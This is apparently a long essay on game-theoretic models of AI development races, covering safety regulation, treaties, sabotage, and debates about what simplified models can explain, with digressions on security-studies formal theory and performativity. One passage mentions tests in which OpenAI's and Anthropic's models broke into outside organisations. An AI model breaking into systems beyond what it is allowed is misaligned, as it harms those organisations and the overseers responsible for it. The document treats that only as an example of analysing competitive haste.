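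When the goal is far away, developers' payoffs come mainly from what they earn each round. In Han and colleagues' example, the market is worth 4 per round and precautions cost 1. Suppose that inspectors catch an unsafe developer half the time and that p is 20%. A safe developer gets the whole market whenever its unsafe rival is caught, so it earns 1.8 per round on average, while the rival earns 0.96. Safe development therefore spreads, even though two unsafe developers would earn 1.2 each and two safe ones earn only 1 each. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking here, for example by inspecting less.

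The table shows what a stricter safety rule does in their example, if inspectors catch unsafe developers half the time.

| Chance of a setback | Goal 100 rounds away | Goal a million rounds away |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Harmful, because unsafe development pays better | Harmful, because developers are already more careful than pays |
| 50% | Helpful, because developers would otherwise be unsafe | Unnecessary, because developers are already safe |
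| 85% | Unnecessary, because developers are already safe | Unnecessary, because developers are already safe |

Whether AGI counts as near depends on money as well as time. A company that expects AGI in five years is in the left-hand column only if a fifth of the prize is much larger than its yearly earnings from ordinary products. As those earnings grow, a company can move towards the right-hand column even if AGI is no further away.

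Welfare in this analysis is the developers' average earnings. In the top right-hand case, two unsafe developers together earn 0.4 more per round than two safe ones. If their setbacks harm outsiders by more than 0.4 per round on average, encouraging risk would be a mistake. Han and colleagues find that their results survive if the developers share the losses from a setback, but that finding doesn't cover losses that fall on the public.

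Cimpeanu and colleagues found less unsafe behaviour when a few developers have many more connections than the rest. They suggest that regulators could influence everyone in such networks by intervening with a small minority.

### Treaties and sabotage

In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, a treaty can help if the shared danger is large enough, or if the two countries face each other repeatedly and can detect a breach. Root's series of games about the same two countries starts with one in which they choose only once. The equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other, even though both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated. Repeated play makes the outcome worse.

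The two papers therefore reach different conclusions about repetition. In Abraham and colleagues' version, repetition can sustain an agreement because a country that accelerates gains once and then faces a rival that races for good. Repetition can instead undermine an agreement if a breach brings a lasting lead. In the baseline game, a developer that goes fast against a careful rival earns 56 once, then 35 in each later generation after the rival starts racing too. If the early lead lets it keep winning 80% of the time even when both race, it earns 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 = 56 in every generation. Being careful earns only 45, so the agreement fails however much the developer values later generations. Negotiators would need to know whether a country that has fallen behind can catch up.

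Whether sabotage is possible also affects how a treaty should work. In Abraham and colleagues' model, countries can speed up but can't attack a rival's programme, so sharing information carries no risk. If sabotage is possible, the inspections that reassure a rival could also show it which data centres to attack. A treaty might then need to protect those sites before opening them to inspectors.

Some of the disagreement arises because Abraham and colleagues' model includes the danger from the start, while only the last of Root's games does. A government that believes the danger is large could therefore cite either paper in support of a treaty.

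### The reversals side by side

| Policy lever | Model | Effect | Assumption responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing capabilities | Armstrong and colleagues | Raises risk compared with total ignorance, but can lower it compared with private information if μ and e are low | The highest score always wins |
| Revealing capabilities | Emery-Xu and colleagues | Lowers risk compared with private information unless the race is very decisive | Luck affects who wins |
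| Publishing all research findings | Gan | Lowers risk | No lab can get ahead of the others |
| Adding competitors | Armstrong and colleagues | Raises risk, except with private information and a high μ | Only weak teams gamble when information is private |
| Adding competitors | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Raises risk | Firms divide a fixed pool of resources |
| Giving each firm more resources | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Lowers risk on arrival if firms are few, raises it if they are many | With many firms, each expects to lose from AGI |
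| Safety regulation | *To regulate or not* | Helps at medium risk if the goal is near, and can do harm if it is far away | Welfare is developers' earnings |
| A treaty between countries that meet repeatedly | RAND | Can sustain restraint | Racing in response to a breach is a real punishment |
| A treaty between countries that meet repeatedly | Root | Restraint is harder than in a single round | Countries can sabotage each other |

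### Contradictions and different questions

Several of these rows describe different policies that share a name. Armstrong and colleagues study what happens when teams learn how capable their rivals are, while Gan studies what happens when they receive their rivals' discoveries. Fudenberg and Koh study whether firms can see if a rival has slowed down. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, which builds on an earlier race model, reports that firms are often more willing to sign a profit-sharing agreement when everyone's capabilities are public.

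All four findings could be true together. An outside evaluator could confirm that a company is keeping to an agreed pace without publishing how capable its AI systems are. This would avoid the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model while providing the reassurance that firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need.

The reversal in Han and colleagues' model also depends on which outcomes a policymaker cares about. Only developers who skip precautions can have a setback, so a stricter rule never makes setbacks more likely, and a regulator who cares only about preventing catastrophe would see no reversal. The rule looks harmful when developers lose more from moving slowly than they gain from having fewer setbacks.

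Emery-Xu and colleagues' model includes Armstrong and colleagues' model as a special case, where m is infinitely large, so the two don't really contradict each other. The remaining question is how much luck there is in AI development, which better data could help answer.

The disagreement about repetition is harder to remove, because two models of the same two countries lead to opposite conclusions on the same question. A smaller disagreement is about how rivals respond when one company slows down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down too if the company's commitment is credible, which can leave every firm better off. In Gan's main scenario, rivals slow only part of the way, and Gan warns that with a different prize structure their response might not reinforce the first company's restraint at all.

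### Results that recur

Philosophers call the search for results that survive a change of assumptions robustness analysis. Four results do fairly well by this test:

- Extra competitors usually raise the risk, apart from the cases already described.
- Races are more dangerous when a small lead is enough to win. This is true in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model for most inputs, and it matches Armstrong and colleagues' finding that risk falls as μ rises.
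- Less hostility makes races safer. In the table for Armstrong and colleagues' model, halving e never raises the risk, whatever the teams know.
- Players can race towards an outcome that they all expect to be bad for them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find this when there are many firms, and Tan finds it with only two players.

In *The Suicide Region* (2025), Tan argues that the race will stop only if whoever deploys AGI bears the cost of ruin, and derives how much private liability this would take. With the earlier sample values for the model, a V of 50 and a 20% risk of catastrophe, leading is better than following by 30. A liability above 150, paid only by the leader after a catastrophe, removes that advantage. But a ruined company can't pay, and the courts might not survive either, so the developer would have to put up the money in advance.

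Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they have a common origin. Emery-Xu and colleagues started from Armstrong and colleagues' equations, and Cimpeanu and colleagues started from Han and colleagues' game. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues built their model separately, but it also assumes that firms must give up speed to become safer. If some safety research also made AI systems more useful, for instance by making them follow instructions more reliably, a developer might do that research to get ahead, and competition could then increase such research. Most of these models would miss this effect, even if they agreed closely with one another.

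## What a deliberately simplified model can explain

Every race model described so far rests on assumptions that are plainly false. The baseline game, for example, assumes that there are two levels of care and that their risks are known exactly. Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about how such a model can explain anything. Their answers bear on the claim, supported by most race models, that competition can lead developers to a risk none of them wants, as it does in the baseline game.

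### Caricature and isolation

Gibbard and Varian (1978), in *Economic Models*, describe a model as a story with a specified structure. The story isn't about any particular company or country, so it is neither true nor false. It becomes a claim about the world only when someone applies it, for instance by treating OpenAI and Anthropic as the two developers in a race model.

An economist may offer a model as an approximation, claiming that its assumptions are close enough to the truth to make its conclusions roughly true. The baseline game would make a poor approximation, since experts' estimates of the danger range from a few percent to 70%. But Gibbard and Varian think economists also use models as caricatures, which distort reality on purpose to bring out one feature. They cite a model by Michael Spence in which college doesn't make workers more productive. Spence didn't believe this, but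 he wanted to isolate the effect of a degree as a signal of ability to employers.

According to Gibbard and Varian, a caricature can help explain something if its conclusion still holds when the modeller exaggerates the same feature in a different way. RAND's model and Roussel and colleagues' model represent the danger differently, but in both, two evenly matched states can end up racing even though each would prefer a joint pause, so that conclusion passes the test. RAND's result that racing is always the best reply to a racing rival fails it, because the result does not hold in Roussel and colleagues' model.

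Russell Dancy replied in the same journal issue that critics of economics object to models for being fictional, not for being rough or selective.

The philosopher Uskali Mäki (2009) argues that false assumptions can help a modeller discover truths, because they isolate one cause from all the others, much as a laboratory does. The baseline game allows an experiment of this kind. Suppose one owner controls both developers and collects both payoffs, and nothing else changes. The owner gets 90 if both are careful, 74 if one is fast and 70 if both are. The owner therefore chooses care for both, and the risk is 10% instead of 30%. Competition is the only difference between the two cases, so within the model it causes the extra 20 percentage points of risk.

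The philosopher Nancy Cartwright accepts the comparison with experiments but thinks it also shows what can go wrong. In *The vanity of rigour in economics* (2007), she argues that criticising economists for unrealistic assumptions is like criticising Galileo for rolling balls down a plane with as little friction as possible. But other unrealistic assumptions can be very misleading, and economists may find them hard to avoid.

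Cartwright (2002), in *The limits of causal order, from economics to physics*, discusses a model by the economist Christopher Pissarides in which unemployed workers lose their skills, employers respond by creating fewer jobs, and unemployment persists. To derive this result, Pissarides assumed two overlapping generations, each in the job market for only two periods, and a fixed rule for matching workers to jobs. Cartwright stresses how finely tuned such details had to be. A result that depends on them may not hold in an economy that has the same loss of skills but a different structure.

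The experiment with a single owner has the same weakness. If a fast developer beat a careful one 60% of the time instead of 80%, separate owners would choose care too, and competition between them would add no risk.

The baseline game also allows only two choices, so developers can't choose to be slightly less careful. This is partly why competition looks harmless in that game when the loser's share is 0.9 and both developers are careful. In the earlier example where developers could choose any speed, the same loser's share leaves a risk of about 5% if k is 1. A single owner there would go slowly enough to bring the risk close to zero, since speed is useful only for beating a rival.

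### Credible worlds, fables and parables

In *Credible Worlds* (2000), the economist Robert Sugden argues that a model is an imaginary world that economists construct, not reality with some parts removed. He says readers judge whether such a world could exist, as they do with a realistic novel.

One of his examples is George Akerlof's model of the used-car market. Owners know how good their cars are, while buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. At a price p, owners sell only cars worth less than p to them. The cars on sale are therefore worth p/2 to their owners on average and 0.75p to a buyer, so nobody buys at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

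Real used cars do sell, but Akerlof wants readers to infer that hidden information reduces trade in real markets too. His algebra doesn't prove this. Sugden compares this kind of inference to expecting segregated housing in Cleveland after finding it in Baltimore and Detroit. Readers can be more confident in the inference if the model's imaginary world is credible, meaning its assumptions fit together and fit what people know about real causes.

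By this standard, the baseline game represents developers' motives well, because real companies want to win and would rather avoid disaster. It represents their knowledge less well. Sugden criticises models that arbitrarily mix very rational behaviour with rough rules of thumb. The baseline game has a similar fault, because its developers know the risk of catastrophe precisely but can't see what their rival is doing.

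The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein (2006) sees little difference between a model and a fable, which leaves out distracting details so that the reader can see the point. He doesn't think models are meant to be testable, and he believes very few of those in economic theory can support serious advice. He later wrote that he had never thought of a model as a tool for prediction. On this view, the baseline game is a reasonable fable about rivalry, but an official shouldn't use its thresholds to set policy.

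Rubinstein also has evidence that formal models can hide important considerations. He asked students how many of a company's 196 workers they would keep after profits fell. When a table listed the profit at each staffing level, only 16% of mathematics students chose the number that maximised profit. When students saw a formula with almost the same values, about 75% of every group tested chose the profit-maximising number. A payoff table for an AI race could similarly lead readers to forget about people outside the race.

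Cartwright used to describe models as fables, but in *Models* (2010) she finds them closer to parables. A fable usually comes with its moral, while readers need something from outside a parable to interpret it. In one parable she discusses, a landowner pays men who worked for an hour as much as men who worked all day, and the events alone don't settle whether the lesson is about wages, generosity or salvation. Readers could likewise take the baseline game to mean that governments should restrain the labs, that the labs should merge, or that a country should race because its rivals will.

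### Schelling's coins

The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is a standard example of a how-possibly explanation, an account of how something could come about, but not necessarily how it did. Schelling told readers to scatter dimes and pennies over an 8-by-8 grid, leaving some squares empty. In one version, a coin stays where it is if at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square that meets this condition.

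Suppose a dime has six neighbours, two of them dimes. That share, 33%, is just enough for it to stay. If one of those two dimes leaves, the share falls to 20%, so the first dime moves too, which may make another dime move. The coins end up in sharply separated areas, although none of them needs to be in the majority to stay. Sugden confirmed this with a computer program.

Schelling wrote that the exercise can at least persuade people that "certain mechanisms could work". On a modest reading, he claimed only that mild preferences could exist and could cause segregation. Sugden thought this reading too weak, because Schelling also described real cafeterias and neighbourhoods to make the preferences believable. Sugden later regretted having called Schelling's approach clearly realist.

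In *Learning from Minimal Economic Models* (2009), the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff argues that people can learn from a model that doesn't resemble the world. For example, someone who believes that only strong prejudice can produce segregation should become less sure after seeing a credible model in which segregation arises without it. Petri Ylikoski and Emrah Aydinonat, in *Understanding with Theoretical Models* (2014), argue that philosophers should consider a cluster of models instead of one. Together, such models add to the list of possible explanations. That list helps a researcher who studies segregation in a particular city, even if the main cause there turns out to be discrimination by landlords.

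In the baseline game, both developers take a serious risk even though they would lose everything in a catastrophe and would prefer that both be careful. Seeing companies take such a risk therefore doesn't prove that their leaders don't care about disaster. This is useful to a reader who would have drawn that conclusion, but one who already expected rivals to cut corners learns much less. The political scientist Stephen Walt has complained that formal theory in security studies often yields trivial results.

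In *The Explanation Paradox* (2012), the philosopher Julian Reiss identifies three statements that each seem plausible but can't all be true:

- Economic models are false.
- Economic models nevertheless explain.
- Only true accounts can explain.

Mäki can deny that the models are false, because he thinks they can be true about the cause they isolate. Reading the race models as how-possibly explanations avoids the conflict by making a weaker claim. A modeller needs only a credible case to show that competition can lead to an unwanted risk, whereas explaining why a particular company took a particular risk requires true statements about that company.

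The race experiment described earlier gives the possibility some empirical support, because people often chose UNSAFE even when two players who always chose SAFE would have earned more. However, every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of this risk-taking was due to competition.

### When different models agree

Robustness analysis could give more support to the race claim, because so many different models imply it. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) defend the method in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, building on the philosopher William Wimsatt's idea that people can trust a result more if they reach it by several independent routes. Modellers make some assumptions to describe the cause they are studying and others only to keep the mathematics manageable. If a result still holds when modellers change the second kind, it is less likely to be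 a by-product of simplification.

The race claim holds in models where developers calculate their best choice and in models where they copy whoever earns most. It also holds whether they choose between two options or along a scale, and whether a disaster harms everyone or only the careless developer.

Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova object in *Buyer Beware* (2011) that such models usually share some false assumptions, so their agreement can't confirm a claim about causes. Cartwright adds that modellers usually don't vary their assumptions much. If each of three models has a 20% chance of being misleading, the chance that all three mislead is less than 1% when the reasons are unrelated, but 20% when the risk comes entirely from one doubtful assumption they share.

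Race models share a core assumption that safety slows development. If safety did not slow development in the baseline game, both developers would be careful and the problem would disappear. A modeller who varied only the other assumptions would not discover this.

Odenbaugh and Alexandrova conclude that robustness analysis is a method of discovery rather than confirmation. Researchers can still use it to decide where to look for evidence. For AI races, data on how much time labs lose to safety work would be more useful than another model that assumes they lose some.

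### From a possible cause to an actual one

Aydinonat, in *Economic Models as Argumentative Devices*, suggests treating models as arguments, which means that somebody has to defend the premises. Suppose an analyst claims that competition explains why OpenAI and Anthropic ran the tests in which their models broke into outside organisations. The analyst would need evidence of several things:

- **A slower, safer option.** If better barriers would have taken only a day to build, pressure to be fast explains little.
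- **Awareness of the risk.** If managers believed that the barriers would hold, the cause was a mistake, which a company without rivals could also make.
- **The influence of rivals.** Internal messages might show managers cutting the preparation short because of a competitor's planned release. Companies might also take more care when their lead is longer, though a leading company may be more careful simply because its models are more dangerous.
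- **The weakness of other explanations.** Inexperience with a new kind of test, or investors who wanted revenue sooner, could also have led to haste.

Even a well-supported explanation of how developers behaved in the past would not by itself justify a policy, because a policy changes the conditions in which they act. Gibbard and Varian make this point against Friedman's view that economists should judge a theory by its predictions. A model can fit existing behaviour by accident, so economists can trust it in a new situation only if its conclusions are accurate because its assumptions are accurate.

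A government also needs to know how large the effects are. In the baseline game, where the prize is worth 100, a fine for going fast makes care the best choice in every case if it exceeds 17. If fast developers beat careful ones 90% of the time, the fine has to exceed 26. A government that wrongly assumed 80% and set the fine at 20 would leave both developers going fast.

Evidence from one setting may not apply in another. Cartwright discusses the economist Amartya Sen's account of how export growth reduced poverty in South Korea by raising the demand for labour. Sen stressed that South Korea had an educated workforce and a government that controlled the banks, and he gave a different account of Sri Lanka. A joint slowdown that worked among American labs, which share courts and regulators, might fail between the United States and China.

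## The dispute over formal theory in security studies

Political scientists argued about the value of formal models long before anyone used one to study AI races. Formal theory here means using mathematics, usually game theory, to derive conclusions from stated assumptions. In the 1990s, as these models spread through the study of war and deterrence, critics asked what they had added.

### The charges

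Donald Green and Ian Shapiro made the broadest attack in *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994). They examined work on American politics rather than war, and argued that its theorists had discovered little and often adjusted their theories to fit the facts. Voting is the classic example. If people care only about who wins, they should vote when pB > C, where p is the chance that one vote decides the election, B is the benefit of the preferred result and C is the trouble of voting. If p is one in ten million and B is worth $10,000, pB is a tenth of a cent, so almost nobody should vote. Millions do, so theorists added a term D for the satisfaction of doing one's duty. With a suitable D, the model fits any turnout, so it explains turnout only if someone measures D separately.

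Walt (1999), in *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?*, brought the criticism to security studies. He thinks a good theory is precise and consistent, original, and supported by evidence, and he values originality and evidence most. He grants that mathematics helps with precision but argues that logical consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. He points to Darwin, who made progress without being able to explain how parents pass traits to their offspring.

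Walt thinks that formal theorists often use elaborate methods to reach obvious conclusions. One example is James Morrow's model of crises in which states are unsure of each other's strength and resolve. One of its results was that states don't start a crisis when they believe the other side has a big advantage. Walt also thinks that formal theorists sometimes give old ideas new names. For example, they write about "costly signals", actions that only a determined state would be willing to take, but Robert Jervis described almost the same thing in 1970 without mathematics.

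Walt also counted how often formal theorists tested their ideas. His figures for four leading journals from 1989 to 1998 add up to 89 articles with a formal model, 35 of which contained systematic evidence.

Even tests of formal models could mislead. In *War and Reason* (1992), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman predicted which of eight outcomes would follow when two European states confronted each other, and compared the predictions with 707 cases. Many of their tests asked only whether one particular outcome had occurred. If the model predicted that state A would capitulate but the two states negotiated instead, a test of whether state B gave way would still count the prediction as a success, because the model correctly implied that B would not. In that test, the model correctly predicted that B would not give way in 442 cases, but the table did not show in how many of them it had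 predicted the actual outcome.

### The replies

The journal *International Security* published five replies in its autumn 1999 issue.

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow, in *Sorting Through the Wealth of Notions*, argue that consistency has to come first, because any conclusion follows from a theory that contradicts itself, so no evidence can count against it. They also admit that a surprising equilibrium they had published with Ethan Zorick resulted from a mathematical error, which was found because every assumption was explicit. They say that one researcher can build a model and another can test it, as theoretical and experimental physicists do. (Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, is a different person from Bruce.)

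Defenders of formal theory also claim practical success. A forecasting model that grew out of Bueno de Mesquita's research uses experts' estimates to predict political decisions. Stanley Feder of the CIA reported that it was accurate about 90% of the time, though how impressive that is depends on how hard the questions were. Feder also reported that the model was right whenever its forecasts differed from those of the analysts who supplied its data, which is better evidence that it added something to their judgment.

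Martin (1999), in *The Contributions of Rational Choice*, calls herself a consumer rather than a producer of formal theory. She values models for connecting separate claims into a coherent set. To test Walt's worry that formal theorists might take over security studies, she counted the methods used in articles from six leading journals between 1994 and 1998 and concluded that it was unfounded.

Niou and Ordeshook (1999), in *Return of the Luddites*, complain that Walt confuses game theory with formal methods in general. But they concede that formal work on security seldom starts from a well-documented pattern in need of explanation, which is where Walt thinks most new theories come from.

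Powell, in *The Modeling Enterprise and Security Studies*, compares formal models to accounting standards, which let outsiders see how a company arrived at its figures. From the same figure of 40% of articles with tests, he concludes that formal theorists do care about evidence. He notes that two of the most influential works in the field, by Kenneth Waltz and Jervis, contained neither mathematics nor systematic tests. Without the equivalent figure for non-formal articles, the 40% can't show that formal theorists test less than their colleagues. Powell also says that no social scientist should be convinced by either his selection of examples or Walt's.

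In *All Mortis, No Rigor*, Zagare (1999) faults Walt for seeming to tolerate contradictions and says formal models give the best protection against bad arguments.

Walt stood by his criticisms in a rejoinder, *A Model Disagreement*. Brown, Coté and colleagues (2000) later edited the exchange into a book, *Rational Choice and Security Studies*.

### Why states fight instead of bargaining

The two sides disagreed most usefully about James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and they could agree on the likely result in advance.

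Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a territory. A would win a war 60% of the time, and each state would lose the equivalent of 10% of the territory by fighting. A then expects 50% from a war and B expects 30%, so any peaceful division that gives A between 50% and 70% is better for both than war. To explain war, we therefore have to show why the states don't find such a division or can't rely on it. Fearon gives two main answers.

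One is private information. Suppose A doesn't know whether war would cost B 5% or 25%, and thinks the two equally likely. If A demands 65% of the territory, B will accept in either case. If A demands 85%, B will accept only if its costs are high. The bigger demand gives A 67.5% on average, because A gets 85% half the time and a war worth 50% the other half. So A demands 85% and takes a 50% chance of war. B can't prevent this by saying its costs are low, because it would say so even if they were high.

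The other answer is the commitment problem. Suppose the territory will yield the same income each year for ten years, and that after one year A's chance of winning a war will rise to 90%. If B fights now, it expects 30% of the income, or three years' worth. If B waits, a later war would be worth nothing to it, so A could take everything. Even if A gives B the whole territory for the first year, B gets only one year's income, so it fights. Both states might prefer a permanent compromise, but A can't make a promise that will bind it once it is stronger.

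Walt calls the article insightful but says its central argument isn't new, because scholars had long known that no authority enforces treaties between states and that secrecy causes miscalculation. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow reply that a lack of enforcement doesn't by itself explain why states reject a bargain that would spare both of them the losses of fighting. They also distinguish private information from ordinary secrets, since inspectors can count a state's missiles but can't verify its resolve.

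Fearon's defenders have the better case here. The ingredients were familiar, but his model shows which of them can cause a war between states that calculate correctly. Walt objects that uncertainty and weak commitments are always present and so can't explain why war happens at one time and not another, but differences in their size can. If B's possible costs in the example were 5% and 15%, the bold demand would be worth 62.5% to A and the safe one 65%, so A would make the safe demand and there would be no war. Walt is right, however, that the article contained no systematic test, and it is hard to measure how uncertain a government was.

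The commitment problem applies directly to AI. A state that expects its rival to become overwhelmingly strong by building AGI has reason to doubt any promise the rival makes beforehand.

### Nuclear deterrence

Both sides also cite nuclear deterrence as evidence. Walt says formal theory played no role in creating deterrence theory, which he traces to Bernard Brodie's reflections on history and Albert Wohlstetter's RAND study of where to base American bombers. Zagare (2013), in *Deterrence Theory, Then and Now*, says that many of the leading theorists of the 1950s and early 1960s did use game theory. Walt accepts that Thomas Schelling's simple games were extremely influential, so the two agree that formal ideas mattered early on but disagree about whether elaborate mathematics has added much since.

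Zagare mainly objects that early deterrence theory was inconsistent. Suppose a challenger gets 2 from leaving things as they are, 3 if it attacks and the defender gives in, and 0 from a nuclear war. The defender gets 1 from giving in and 0 from war. Once attacked, a rational defender gives in. The challenger knows this and attacks, so deterrence fails. In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, Zagare points out that earlier theorists could make deterrence work only by assuming that states are rational when others threaten them and irrational when they make threats themselves.

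He and Marc Kilgour instead assumed that some defenders prefer fighting to giving in. If the challenger thinks it faces such a defender with probability q, attacking is worth 3(1 − q), so it holds back when q is above one third. Schelling had also seen the difficulty, and suggested that a state could threaten to raise the risk of a war that neither side would start on purpose.

Formal work also exposed a gap in Schelling's reasoning. He had argued that two states could end up in nuclear war because each feared that the other was about to strike first. According to Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow, Powell showed that this argument depends on the unstated assumption that neither state can end the crisis by surrendering what is at stake. If either can, nuclear war happens only by accident.

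Walt was less impressed with the policy advice. Kilgour and Zagare's model led them to recommend arms control, hardened missile silos and a force that could survive an attack and retaliate, all of which strategists had favoured for decades.

In *Tri-polar Deterrence*, Zagare says that inconsistency lets theorists draw almost any conclusion they like, and that this is why believers in classical deterrence have given opposite advice on whether nuclear weapons should spread to more countries. But opposite advice doesn't prove that a theory is inconsistent. Stephen Quackenbush used Zagare's own theory to argue that missile defences can make deterrence more stable, while Zagare thinks American defences would probably undermine it if they antagonised Russia or China. Zagare compares this to two economists who use the same model but expect different growth rates. His explanation is reasonable when,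 as here, readers can identify the assumption that separates the two conclusions.

### Usefulness as the test

Walt also doubted that policymakers could use formal work. For *What Do Policymakers Want From Us?* (2014), Paul Avey and Michael Desch surveyed current and former senior US national security officials, and a little over 200 replied, about a quarter of those on their list. The officials followed academic research and valued case studies and expertise on particular regions, but they rated formal models among the least useful kinds of work.

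The survey drew so few replies that it may over-represent officials interested in academic work. It also measured opinions of methods, and officials may use an idea without knowing it came from a model. An official who worries that a rival's promises won't last is using Fearon's argument, even without having read the article. Still, the survey gives reason to doubt that governments would use an AI race model published only as equations.

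Kevin Clarke and David Primo also judge models by their usefulness, but they reject Walt's demand for tests. In *A Model Discipline* (2012), they compare models to maps. A subway map distorts distances, but passengers don't call it false, because it gets them to the right station. Political scientists often derive a prediction from a model and then check it against statistics. Clarke and Primo think this achieves little because everybody already knows the model's assumptions are false. A failed prediction reveals nothing new, and a successful one can't make the assumptions true.

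A model, like a transit map, has to be right about the features its user relies on. Passengers can ignore distorted distances on a map, but not a connection between two lines that doesn't exist. RAND's model leaves out private companies, which an official can accept when asking whether distrust could keep two countries racing, but not when deciding how to regulate those companies.

### Which arguments apply to AI races

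The case for explicit assumptions applies fully to models of AI races. For example, readers can spot the mismatch between the RAND report's policy discussion and its formula only because the report states the formula. But a model's consistency isn't enough to choose a policy, since the race models that support opposite policies are mostly consistent.

Walt's complaint about originality fits some results better than others. Few people need a model to learn that rivals may cut corners on safety, but it is less obvious that safer technology can leave the risk of catastrophe unchanged because developers respond by going faster, or that telling rivals how capable they are can make a race more dangerous.

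Testing is the hardest problem for formal models of AI races. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow's division of labour works when someone can eventually test the models, but no race to AGI has finished, and the first catastrophe might leave nobody to learn from it. The CIA's forecasting model could be checked against many political decisions with known outcomes, and no comparable record exists for AI races. This makes Green and Shapiro's warning especially relevant, along with Allison's about reasoning backwards from actions to goals, because an analyst can always choose a payoff for winning that makes a race look rational.

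Powell's point about comparison weakens this objection to the models. People who argue about AI races without formal models have no finished race to test their claims against either. The claim that a rival will build AGI if we don't depends on assumptions about payoffs as much as RAND's model does, but those assumptions are left unstated.

Researchers can also test parts of a formal model before the race ends. For example, the models by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and by Gan make different predictions about how much rivals slow down when one company does. OpenAI delayed its latest AI model in September 2026, so researchers could compare how much computing power its competitors devoted to new AI models before and after the delay. One case wouldn't show which prediction is right, because competitors might also slow down after their own accidents or speed up for unrelated reasons.

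## Whether publishing race models changes the race

Researchers who compare companies' behaviour with a model's predictions have to assume that the companies would have acted the same way if nobody had published the model. But executives and officials can read AI race models. They might race harder because a model leads them to expect that their rivals will, or hold back because it shows them where the race could end.

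Sociologists call this performativity, the effect a theory has on the world it describes when people use or believe it. Donald MacKenzie (2006), in *Is Economics Performative?*, applied the idea to financial theory. Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, quotes the levels that MacKenzie distinguishes:

- Generic performativity: participants or regulators use some part of a theory.
- Effective performativity: their use of it has an effect on events.
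- Barnesian performativity, named after the sociologist Barry Barnes: their use of it makes the world more like the theory.
- Counterperformativity: their use of it makes the world less like the theory.

MacKenzie's main example is a formula for pricing options, which give their owner the right to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. In *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003), he and Yuval Millo studied the Chicago Board Options Exchange, where traders began using the formula in the 1970s. They conclude that the formula came to fit prices partly because traders used it to find mispriced options, and partly because the market changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate. But investors also used option theory to design portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling shares as prices fell. These sales may have deepened the crash of October 1987, which was practically impossible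 under the theory's assumptions.

A race model would be Barnesian if reading it led governments to race, and counterperformative if they became alarmed and signed a treaty instead. The absence of a race after such a treaty would not show that the model had been wrong.

Mäki thinks "performativity" is the wrong word. Someone who says "I promise" makes a promise by saying it, but nobody can make a market behave like a formula by writing the formula down. People have to learn it, believe it and act on it, so the connection is causal and often indirect. A race model therefore changes the race only if somebody with influence over AI comes across it, accepts it and then does something they would not otherwise have done, and researchers can check for each of these steps. *The modes of performativity* (Unal, Polillo and colleagues, 2025), a review that MacKenzie co-wrote, lists a credible account,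 legitimate proponents and a receptive audience among the conditions for success. RAND's report meets these conditions better than most race models do.

### Game theory in the Cold War

In *Prisoners of Reason* (2015), the political theorist S. M. Amadae makes a strong case that strategists who treated the nuclear standoff as a prisoner's dilemma made mutual restraint look irrational, even for governments that preferred it. She argues that this reasoning helped move American strategy from relying on the threat of retaliation towards preparing to fight a nuclear war, as in the nuclear targeting directive President Carter signed in 1980. But American war plans already gave priority to Soviet nuclear forces in the 1950s, so some of what she attributes to the theory may predate its use.

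In *The World the Game Theorists Made* (2015), the historian Paul Erickson describes a looser kind of influence, in which people in many fields borrowed parts of game theory, such as the payoff table, without taking on the whole. In the 1960s the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency paid leading game theorists to study negotiations in which each side has secrets. Their work became a foundation of the theory of repeated games, but it is hard to point to a treaty that it changed.

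Bruce Kuklick, another historian, is more sceptical. In *Blind Oracles* (2006) he argues that the strategists' ideas mostly served to justify what officials had already decided. If he is right, the Cold War provides many examples of generic performativity but few of effective performativity.

The bombing of North Vietnam shows why historians can disagree. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), Pentagon official John McNaughton asked his friend Thomas Schelling in 1964 how bombing could be used to coerce the North. They could not think of any activity that the United States could ask North Vietnam to stop, that it would stop under bombing, and that the Americans could see had stopped. Schelling advised that any bombing should last no more than about three weeks, but the campaign ran from March 1965 to late 1968. Its gradual escalation resembles Schelling's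 published ideas about sending signals through force, which fits Amadae's view. But officials kept the idea and ignored his doubts about applying it, as Kuklick would expect.

### What the name of a game does

Laboratory experiments can test one part of the mechanism, because researchers can change how they describe a game without changing its payoffs. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had American students play a prisoner's dilemma for money over several rounds. They called it the Community Game for some students and the Wall Street Game for others. About two thirds cooperated in the first round of the Community Game, compared with about one third in the Wall Street Game. Before the experiment, staff in the students' dormitories had picked the students they thought most and least likely to cooperate, but their picks were almost no help in predicting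 who cooperated.

In *Social Framing Effects* (2012), Tore Ellingsen, Magnus Johannesson and colleagues found a similar effect when both players chose at once, but not when one player moved after seeing the other's choice. If the friendly name made people want to cooperate, it should have worked in both versions. Ellingsen and colleagues conclude that the name changes what players expect of each other.

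Expectations affect some games more than others. In the baseline game with a 50% risk from a fast winner, which is a stag hunt, a developer goes fast if it thinks its rival is more than about 42% likely to do so. If a report describing the race as a prisoner's dilemma raised that estimate from 30% to 50% for both developers, both would switch from careful to fast. When the risk from a fast winner is 30%, as in the original game, the report would change nothing, because going fast is best whatever the rival does. So calling the game a prisoner's dilemma can start a race through expectations only if the real game is something else.

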